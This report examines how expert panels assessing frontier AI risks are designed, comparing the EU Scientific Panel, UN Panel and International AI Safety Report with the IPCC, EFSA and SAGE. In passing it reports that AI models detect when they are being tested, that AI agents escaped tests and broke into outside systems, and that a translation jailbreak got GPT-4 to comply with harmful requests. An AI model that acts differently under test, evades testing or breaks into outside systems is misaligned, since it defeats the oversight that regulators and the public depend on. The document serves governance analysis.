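# Designing expert scientific panels to assess the systemic risks of frontier AI models

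## What scientific advisory panels are, and which ones assess frontier AI

A scientific advisory panel is a group of experts whom a government or an international body appoints to tell decision-makers what the evidence shows. Ministers, regulators or diplomats, not the panel, make the decisions and answer for the results. Governments have long relied on such panels for questions that officials cannot judge alone, such as whether a food additive is safe, how fast an epidemic will spread, or how far the climate will warm. Since 2023 they have also set up panels on artificial intelligence. Three of these assess the most capable AI models: the Scientific Panel under the European Union's AI Act, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the group of researchers who write the International AI Safety Report.

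A panel can get the science wrong, lean towards whoever appoints or pays its members, or produce a correct and impartial report that nobody acts on. The best-known theories of science advice mostly explain why officials use some reports and ignore others, and explain much less about what makes a report correct.

### Frontier models and systemic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, identifies roughly the same models through three linked definitions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks competently, and other firms can build it into many products. High-impact capabilities are those that equal or surpass the capabilities of the most advanced such models. Systemic risk is "a risk that is specific to the high-impact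 capabilities" of these models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be able to spread at scale from the model's maker to the firms and people who use products containing the model.

The Act therefore places a model in the top category because it is among the most advanced, whether or not anyone has shown that it does harm, and the model may leave the category as the field advances. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the list of such models may change with the state of the art and as society adapts to more capable AI.

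A model's rank is hard to measure, so the law uses the amount of computation in its training as a proxy. Under *Article 51* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates this total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over 10^25.

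This number is useful because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but it is a rough guide to ability and a rougher one to danger. According to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers now get large gains by letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. Those operations are not part of training, so a model can get better at hard problems without raising its count under the Act. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission classify a model as equivalent to those with high-impact capabilities, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the EU's Scientific Panel. The Commission must also amend the threshold when it no longer reflects the state of the art. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises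 the uncertainty about these models instead of resolving it. That seems fair, though it is hard to see what fixed definition would have lasted. Because the definition is not fixed, the experts who advise on classification help decide what the law covers.

"Systemic risk" has two meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for broad social effects, namely disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy. They classify cyberattacks and biological weapons as "malicious use", and loss of control over AI systems as "malfunctions". In EU practice, these are central cases of systemic risk. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

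### Assessing a risk and managing it

Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and risk management decides what to do about it. A US National Research Council committee gave this distinction its standard form in its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The report split assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, relate dose to response, estimate exposure, and characterise the resulting risk. Scientists would carry out these steps, and officials would then weigh the result against cost, law and public feeling. For AI, experts would estimate how much a model helps a novice to make a pathogen, and a regulator would decide whether the company may sell the model.

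Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, doubts that anyone can find this line between assessment and management just by looking for it. *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (Jasanoff, 1987) examines American disputes over the regulation of substances that cause cancer. Opponents pick apart each other's scientific claims, and the regulator then has to assemble a plausible scientific case for the rule. In Jasanoff's account, everyone involved uses the words "science" and "policy" to claim the right to interpret the evidence. Suppose high doses of a chemical give rats tumours, and nobody knows what low doses do to people, so someone has to choose an assumption. Whether that choice belongs to scientists or officials depends on whether it counts as assessment or management. The same problem arises with AI when a panel must decide how much help to a novice is "significant",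 or how far to trust a safety test that the model may have recognised as a test.

Jasanoff later widened the claim. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a summary of her own work, she writes that the act of giving advice creates the boundary. Jasanoff (2020), in *Judgment Under Siege*, adds that many contested risks typically have no single correct answer on which everyone could agree. Her detailed case studies, many of them American, show convincingly that the boundary moves and that people fight over it, but they do not show that drawing one is pointless. Pohl (2008), in *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research*, reports that Jasanoff herself regards the boundary as indispensable, because without one a decision under uncertainty can stall altogether. For a panel, somebody therefore has to agree the boundary in advance and revisit it.

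### Bodies that answer to both sides

If the line between science and politics is negotiated, it helps to have a place to negotiate it. The political scientist David Guston proposed the boundary organization, a body that sits between science and politics and answers to both. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston (2001) accepts that no unbridgeable chasm divides science from the rest of life, but worries that too flexible a border could threaten important values and interests. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three criteria for such a body. First, it gives people the opportunity to produce things both sides can use, such as a patent, which a scientist can cite as proof of priority and a politician as proof of productivity. *Applying gene flow science to environmental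 policy needs* gives risk assessments as another example. Second, it involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. Third, it is separately accountable to each side.

Guston takes that last condition from principal-agent theory, the economics of delegation. Someone who delegates a task cannot be sure of having picked the right agent and cannot see everything the agent does afterwards. A minister who appoints a panel has both problems, because the minister cannot judge the members' competence or how careful they are. Scientists likewise cannot see whether officials pressured the drafters. Guston expects a body that depends on both groups for money, data or reputation to remain stable, because it has reason to keep both satisfied.

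The evidence for the idea is thin. The workshop looked at five candidates, including the American agricultural extension services, which link farmers to university researchers, and the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. Guston and colleagues called the exercise a "plausibility probe", not a formal test. They chose bodies that seemed to fit the definition and did not compare them with bodies that answer to only one side. One of their own illustrations, the US Office of Technology Assessment, also shows the limits of double accountability. It had a reputation for neutral advice to Congress, but a new Congress abolished it in 1995, mainly to save money. Bernstein and Compagnon (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, ask how useful the concept is in the study of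 international relations, where it is now common. It at least draws attention to who can punish a panel, and for what.

### Why officials use some advice and ignore the rest

The most influential account of when science affects decisions is *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues. It suggests that scientific work is more likely to do so when its audiences see it as salient, credible and legitimate at the same time.

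*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), the working paper behind the article, builds the idea up from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. Unless they talk, the scientist may answer a question the official does not have, so the advice needs salience, meaning relevance to a choice that somebody faces. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official must decide whom to believe, so the advice also needs credibility, meaning that it appears to meet scientific standards. If a second official has different interests, the advice needs legitimacy as well, because each official will want to know whether the experts framed the problem fairly and took everyone's concerns into account.

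All three are perceptions that differ between audiences. Few users can check the science, so they judge credibility by who took part, which organisation stands behind the work and whether interests seem to have influenced it. Cash and colleagues hold that each quality has a threshold, and that work that falls below any one threshold will probably have no effect, however well it does on the other qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that its process included too few of their scientists and reflected too little of their point of view.

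Improving one of the three qualities can also weaken another. If officials help set the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but the science may seem less credible. Scientists who work in private protect their credibility but risk answering questions that are less useful to officials. A wider membership makes the process fairer, though it can make the question less clear or the result look political. Sometimes one change improves all three qualities, as when scientists from poorer countries bring knowledge that an assessment had lacked. Company engineers are a difficult case for an AI panel because they know the models best, but their presence would make many readers suspicious.

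The working paper draws on a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and original case studies in water management, climate forecasting, farm research and fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on warning systems, reports that the 2003 article drew on more than 30 cases. The paired cases are the most persuasive. In south-west Nebraska, a local water manager and a county adviser brought farmers, state officials and federal geologists together to build models of a shrinking aquifer, which they used to answer questions the farmers had asked. Several districts in Texas lacked such go-betweens, and by the late 1990s they were ready to limit pumping but had no information that would convince their voters. However, Texas and Nebraska differ in other ways, and nobody measured the thresholds for the three qualities beforehand, so one can always blame a failure on a quality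 that fell short. Cash and colleagues admit that they had found no formula for balancing the three.

Later research has cast doubt on the importance of credibility in particular. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than seventy policy-makers about urban water. They cared most about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, and ranked credibility and legitimacy much lower. Tangney, in *What use is CRELE?*, replied by pointing to ambiguities in how researchers commonly use the three terms. Another possible explanation is that officials rank credibility low because the research that reaches them has already been accepted as credible. Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts did a quantitative study of 15 environmental decisions. According to a summary from the University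 of Vermont, contact with stakeholders during the research predicted influence on policy better than perceived credibility did. However, the sample was small, and every case used the same software for valuing nature, so credibility may not have varied much.

The framework is still used despite the criticism. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to health, together with the idea of boundary organizations, and Cash and Belloy (2020), in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, offer what they call a tentative defense of its usefulness. Salience has the strongest support of the three, since even the critics endorse it under other names. None of this work tests whether the advice was true, and a panel that looks credible to ministers could still be wrong about what a model can do.

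### The three AI panels

The **EU Scientific Panel** is the only one of the three with a role in enforcing a law. The European Commission set it up under Article 68 of the AI Act, and its 60 members were appointed on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is their chair. The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It produces opinions and recommendations and can issue qualified alerts. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models.

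The **UN Panel** has a far wider scope. The General Assembly created it by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, which the United Nations traces to a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Preliminary Report, which the United Nations (2026) announced on 1 July, covers opportunities as well as risks in seven domains, including AI science, human rights and child safety. Governments discussed it in Geneva the following week, and the first full report is due in 2027.

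The **International AI Safety Report** is a publication that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 people write the text and more than 100 experts contribute, with no fixed term. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The report contains no policy recommendations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute.

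The three bodies draw on some of the same people. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU one. The published lists show that ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio and Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to write, advise on or review the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Agreement among the three bodies is therefore still evidence, but weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

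### Three older bodies to compare them with

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the **IPCC** in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and it recruits several hundred unpaid authors for each assessment. They review published research over a cycle of five to seven years but do no new research for the assessment. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

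Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or **SAGE**, gives ministers a joint expert view during emergencies, often within days. It has no standing membership. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser calls in whichever experts an emergency needs. During the Covid-19 pandemic, SAGE met more than 100 times in about two years.

The European Food Safety Authority (**EFSA**) is a permanent EU agency in Parma. The EU created it in 2002, after the mad cow disease crisis, on the principle that those who assess a risk should not also manage it. Panels of outside experts, supported by agency staff, publish scientific opinions on matters such as pesticides and additives. The Commission and the member states then decide what to allow.

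| Body | Whom it advises | Experts and term | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | AI Office, national authorities | 60, for 24 months | Opinions, qualified alerts |
| UN Panel | UN member states | 40, for three years | Regular assessments, thematic briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and the public | Over 100, no fixed term | A report, about once a year |
| IPCC | Governments, climate negotiators | Several hundred, for one assessment | Assessments every five to seven years |
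| SAGE | UK ministers | Varies with the emergency | Meeting minutes and papers |
| EFSA panels | Commission, Parliament, member states | Outside experts, for five years | Scientific opinions |

### What makes AI a hard case

Climate scientists work largely from public measurements, but the companies that make frontier models hold most of the evidence about them. The European Commission counted only a handful of these companies in 2024. They know what went into the training, what their internal tests found and what went wrong in use. EFSA also depends on company data, but a firm must submit its studies to get a pesticide approved for sale, whereas a frontier model needs no such approval. Outside testing can fill only part of the gap, and it is getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before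 release.

The models also change faster than a panel can report on them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December the strongest public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", but the February figure was clearly out of date within ten months. An assessment cycle as long as the IPCC's would span many generations of models. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for firmer evidence may leave people exposed. According to the United Nations, the UN Panel warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

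People with first-hand experience of training frontier models have usually worked for one of the few companies that do it, and many other potential panel members rely on those companies for research money or access to models. The EU panel's members must have no conflict of interest with AI providers, and the European Commission describes most of them as academics. At least two, though, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. If the panel excluded everyone who had worked for an AI provider, it would lose some of the members who know best how these companies build and test their models.

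## What the panel is asked to do and what it may do unasked

A panel's mandate is the text that sets its task, including who may put questions to it, whether members may take up a matter nobody has raised, and whether they may recommend action. Its wording can decide a finding before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. The panel would have to answer no if a regulator asked whether anyone had shown the model to be safe, and also if the regulator asked whether anyone had shown it to be dangerous. The first answer would probably lead to restrictions, while the second would probably leave the model on sale.

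AI researchers disagree about which of these questions to ask. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts Luca Righetti, who assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti's approach requires demanding tests because, although a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, one that can answer them may not help much either. He therefore wants tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a bioweapon. Whoever drafts the panel's question takes a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

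### The IPCC: relevant to policy but neutral about it

Under the IPCC's governing principles, its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", though they may cover facts that bear on particular policies. People usually shorten this to "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Experts draft an outline for each report and governments approve it. Only governments can commission additional reports.

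IPCC authors stay neutral mainly by writing conditional statements. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C. The IPCC replied in October 2018 that, in modelled pathways that hold warming to about that level, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It did not say that anyone should follow such a pathway. Within days, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the national emissions target, and in June 2019 Parliament adopted net zero by 2050. A panel can evidently have great influence without recommending anything, at least when governments have already named the goal.

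The neutrality is incomplete, though, because a panel that describes options has to choose which ones to describe. Many of the modelled pathways relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in 2018 that these pathways made a largely untried technology look like an ordinary policy option. Their argument is a historical interpretation and cannot show what governments would have done otherwise. If an AI panel compared several ways to manage a dangerous model but left out a pause in development, it would steer the decision even if it made no recommendation.

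### EFSA: two institutions for two tasks

Under Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, EFSA assesses risks, and the Commission and the member states decide what to allow. When deciding, they must take EFSA's assessment into account, but they may also weigh other legitimate factors, such as economic effects, and apply the precautionary principle. EFSA's experts do not have to consider a pesticide's value to farmers, so they have less reason to bias their estimate of its risk.

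The Commission, the European Parliament and any member state can ask EFSA for an opinion, and EFSA can also issue one on its own initiative. If a request is unclear, EFSA may refuse it or propose a different wording, which is useful because a badly worded question can damage an assessment as much as a badly chosen panel member can.

Some value judgements remain in the science even when the institutions are separate. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe as a food additive, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned the additive in early 2022. British regulators and their advisers examined much the same evidence, thought it did not support so strong a conclusion, and left the additive on sale in Great Britain. The two sides differed partly over how much doubt the word "safe" allows. Jasanoff described the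 same difficulty in American disputes over cancer-causing substances, and the EU's division of labour moved it into the assessment without resolving it.

In drug regulation, by contrast, a committee of the European Medicines Agency assesses a drug's benefits and risks and recommends whether to authorise it, and the European Commission usually agrees. So an expert body can recommend action and remain credible. But this committee has an advantage that AI panels lack, because a company must prove that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks before selling it.

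### SAGE: answering the government's questions

SAGE works much more closely with the people it advises. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who normally chairs it, brings it questions from ministers and officials. This arrangement made its advice quick and relevant during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the quality of the questions limited the quality of the advice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its Module 2 report, published in November 2025, that the government had not given SAGE clear objectives, and that this limited how useful the advice could be. Scientists can estimate how far closing schools would slow an epidemic, but they cannot say whether that is enough until they know whether ministers want to keep hospitals from overflowing or to keep infections as low as possible. If ministers do not state their aim, the advisers must either guess it, and so set policy themselves, or give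 advice that fits no particular decision.

The inquiry also looked at what ministers did not ask SAGE, notably about economics, which the Treasury handled. On 21 September 2020, with infections rising, SAGE shortlisted measures for immediate consideration, including a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown. It noted in its minutes that policymakers would have to weigh economic effects and other harms alongside the epidemiology. Ministers announced milder measures the next day, and England entered a second lockdown on 5 November. The public could later read SAGE's reasoning, but there was no comparable group of outside economists whose papers they could also read.

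The inquiry could compel documents and testimony, so its account of who asked whom for what is strong evidence. Its view that clearer objectives would have made the advice more useful is harder to test, because nobody can observe what advice those objectives would have produced. I still expect the problem to recur with AI, because a panel may estimate the danger of releasing a model while nobody estimates as carefully the benefits lost by withholding it.

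### How a qualified alert works

The EU Scientific Panel answers the AI Office's questions, much as SAGE answered those of ministers, but it also has a formal right to act on its own initiative. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members may decide at any time to prepare a qualified alert or take up another of the panel's tasks. The AI Office cannot forbid this, but the Commission pays the rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and the contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The regulation does not give the panel a right like EFSA's to reword an unclear request.

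Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, the panel can act unasked if it has "reason to suspect" either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that a model meets the conditions for classification as one with systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard of proof, which is sensible because members may not yet have seen inside the model. The requirement that a risk be "concrete" is stricter. A general worry that new models are becoming harder to monitor would probably not qualify until members could tie it to a particular model and harm.

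Members can gather evidence before they decide. Three of the 60 can ask for a hearing with companies, researchers or other interested groups. The chair "may" then pass the request to the secretariat, so the three members cannot force a hearing. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so hearings are poorly suited to discussing secrets. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company.

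To issue the alert, the panel needs a simple majority of its 60 members, which is 31 votes. The regulation requires a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If 45 members take part, 31 votes is 69% of them, and if only 30 take part, they cannot issue an alert even if they all agree. The panel's own rules could reduce the effect of absences, because the European Commission allows them to include a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing.

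The Commission justifies the majority rule on the grounds that an alert could have consequences for the company concerned. The rule stops a few alarmed members from speaking for the whole panel, and it gives an alert more weight. But it also means that the dozen members who know most about biological weapons must persuade at least 19 colleagues from other fields before they can issue an alert.

The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts, and explain why the panel is issuing it. Members may add anything else they consider relevant, including information they have gathered themselves. They send the alert through a secure interface, which also lets them correct or withdraw it.

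The AI Office then has two weeks from the day it has a complete alert to decide what to do. Until it decides, it may ask for more information, and the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. If the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the decision is due on 15 March. But if the AI Office asks a question on 12 March and the panel replies on 26 March, the decision is due on 9 April. The regulation sets no limit on the number of such requests. They may often be necessary, since the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But an office that wanted to avoid a difficult decision could use the same rule to delay it.

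If the AI Office decides against any measures, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for doing so, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information. The office must also inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on an alert, but it does not have to tell the board about an alert that it closes. Requiring the office to give both the panel and the board written reasons for closing an alert would take little effort and would make it harder to suppress a warning.

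If the AI Office does act, it has several powers:

1. It can have the Commission request documents and other information from the provider.
2. It can evaluate the model, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* mentions alerts about a concrete risk as a particular reason to do so. The Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, and may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.
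3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, a request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers suitable commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

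An alert on the second ground can lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

Follow-up to an alert is not automatic. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 provides only that the European Commission "may" use its powers. The two-week limit applies only to the first decision.

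When the AI Office launches a measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it. This departs from EFSA's model, because members of the panel that issued the alert then help shape the response. The Commission gets advice from people who already understand the problem, but critics could say that the panel is defending its own warning. The secretariat could address this criticism by choosing members who did not prepare the alert.

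The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far and mentions none. This is fairly weak evidence, because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, about two months before that year ended.

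Then, in the summer, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into outside systems in a wave of incidents. The panel's known contribution was questions for the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office would have learned little from an alert that it had not already read in the news. It was also unclear whether the Act covered the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk notes, citing the same New York Times report. The alert procedure will be properly tested when the panel sees a danger that the AI Office has missed or would rather not pursue.

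### The UN Panel and the case for separate panels

The UN Panel cannot trigger an investigation. Resolution 79/325 calls for an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", the IPCC's formula, and limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The formula may work less well for AI. The IPCC could write "if warming is to stay near 1.5°C" because governments had chosen that number. Governments have set no comparable limit for the risks of AI, so the UN Panel must either supply its own conditions or describe the evidence without connecting it to a choice.

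Its subject is also very broad. If the 40 members were divided equally among the seven domains of the Preliminary Report, each domain would have fewer than six. At its November meeting, the EU panel discussed work in five areas, all concerning model evaluation or particular risks. An equal split of its 60 members would put 12 in each. In practice, members work across several areas, but the EU panel probably still covers each area in much more depth.

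There is still a good case for one broad panel. Many countries have few AI specialists and could not follow several assessments at once. Governments that worry more about access to AI than about loss of control would have little reason to support a body that studied only catastrophic risks. A single panel can also examine how benefits and risks affect each other, and it avoids the confusion of rival official reports.

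In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues proposed a broad assessment led by the UN, alongside a separate, narrower and more independent one that would continue what is now the International AI Safety Report. They doubted that one process could have both the political support of the UN's members and the speed and scientific depth that advanced AI requires. Events have roughly followed this plan, since both processes now exist.

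The argument rests on comparisons with other fields and on judgement, and nobody has tested the two designs side by side. The IPCC combines them, as one organisation with separate working groups on physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. I find the case for separation stronger for AI, mainly because a narrow group can publish without waiting for agreement on everything else. But separate panels also let governments quote whichever report suits them.

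### Proposals for a monitoring body

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal that suggests a different kind of mandate. The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models and raise the possibility of an international oversight body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal at launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the support at 21 countries and the European Commission.

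Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to back it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney chaired before becoming Canada's prime minister. That board watches for weaknesses in the world's financial system and coordinates national regulators, but it cannot bind them. If Canada intends the same design, the new board would influence governments but have no direct power over AI companies.

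A scientific panel reviews the available evidence and reports on it periodically. A monitoring body would have to watch continuously, so it would need a steady supply of information from companies and governments that may not want to give it. The political obstacle is considerable. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation. The EU nevertheless renewed its efforts after the US midterm elections in November.

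Scholefield and colleagues go well beyond monitoring and propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The network would both assess and manage risk, a combination that EU food law was written to prevent. The treaty would apply above a threshold of training computation, and the earlier proposals they review set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The threshold would have to change as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Miotti and Wasil suggest that governments meet at least once a year to review it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a review may be necessary every couple of months.

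## How governments appoint, staff and edit panels

Members of the EU panel can begin work on an alert without anyone's permission, and the UN Panel can choose the subjects of its briefs. Governments can still influence what such panels conclude, because they choose the members, employ the staff who organise the work and, in some cases, change the text before publication. Governments play a large part in editing IPCC reports, but the AI panels have mostly excluded them from editing, so their influence on these panels depends more on appointments and staffing.

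### National quotas on the EU panel

The European Commission chose the EU panel's 60 members itself. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026). Under the Commission's regulation, each EU member state should have between one and three nationals on the panel, as should Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60. That leaves at most 12 for the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China.

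Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, objected to these rules before the Commission made its choice. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) says that member states, which had to approve the regulation, used that power to press for quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready to assess the most advanced models. Earlier EU expert groups had been full of AI generalists, with mixed results, and he wanted people who had tested frontier models without working for the companies that built them. An exception in the regulation would have helped, since it lets the Commission leave out a country that has no qualified applicant, or whose inclusion would leave important fields uncovered.

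The Commission hardly used the exception. Its list of members includes nationals of all 27 EU states, and Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 countries with none. Seven countries have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from outside the 30 countries, one short of the limit, which suggests that the four-fifths rule may have kept some outsiders off the panel.

But the quotas are based on nationality, not on where people work, so the panel lost less expertise than Zenner feared. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the three Germans, co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests frontier models for deception. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three Swedes, has worked for METR, a Californian evaluator. Both are the kind of people Zenner asked for. The list doesn't show whom the Commission turned down to make room for others.

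There is also a good case for quotas. National authorities enforce much of the AI Act and may ask the panel for help, which is easier to give if a member knows the country's institutions and language. Language can also matter to the science. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests 79% of the time by trying translations into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. That model is long out of date, but experts from three or four large countries might not have thought of the test. The upper limit is useful too, because AI safety is a small field. If the Commission chose members on reputation alone, the panel might consist largely of former colleagues who make the same mistakes.

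Nobody appears to have measured whether quotas make a panel more or less accurate. The short terms may threaten independence more than the quotas do. The Commission decides every two years whether to renew each member, so anyone who wants to stay has a reason not to annoy it. A single longer term would remove that incentive, though the panel would be slower to bring in people who know the newest models.

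### The vote on the UN Panel

Competition for the UN Panel was stiffer. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries for 40 places, or about 65 per place. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025; resolution 79/325) required the Secretary-General to publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. He had to weigh expertise, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not join. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that negotiators added the nationality limit and the ban on UN staff in June 2025.

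In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the whole list by 117 votes to two. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States had asked for the recorded vote and called the panel an "overreach" of the UN's mandate. It objected to the panel's existence, so no change to the selection procedure could have met its objection.

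The American delegate also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. This objection has more substance. An early United Nations (2025) outline called for a selection committee to oversee nominations, but the resolution did not create one. Instead, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which leads the UN's work on AI policy, reviewed the candidates. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, called their review independent, but a public explanation of how they narrowed 2,600 names to 40 would be more convincing.

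Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments, but a government can still put pressure on a member who lives under its laws and may work for one of its institutions. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such ties but does not say who decides whether a tie is disqualifying. Because the Assembly voted on a single list, a country that objected to one name could not easily vote against that person alone, though this kind of vote does discourage governments from trading support for each other's favourites.

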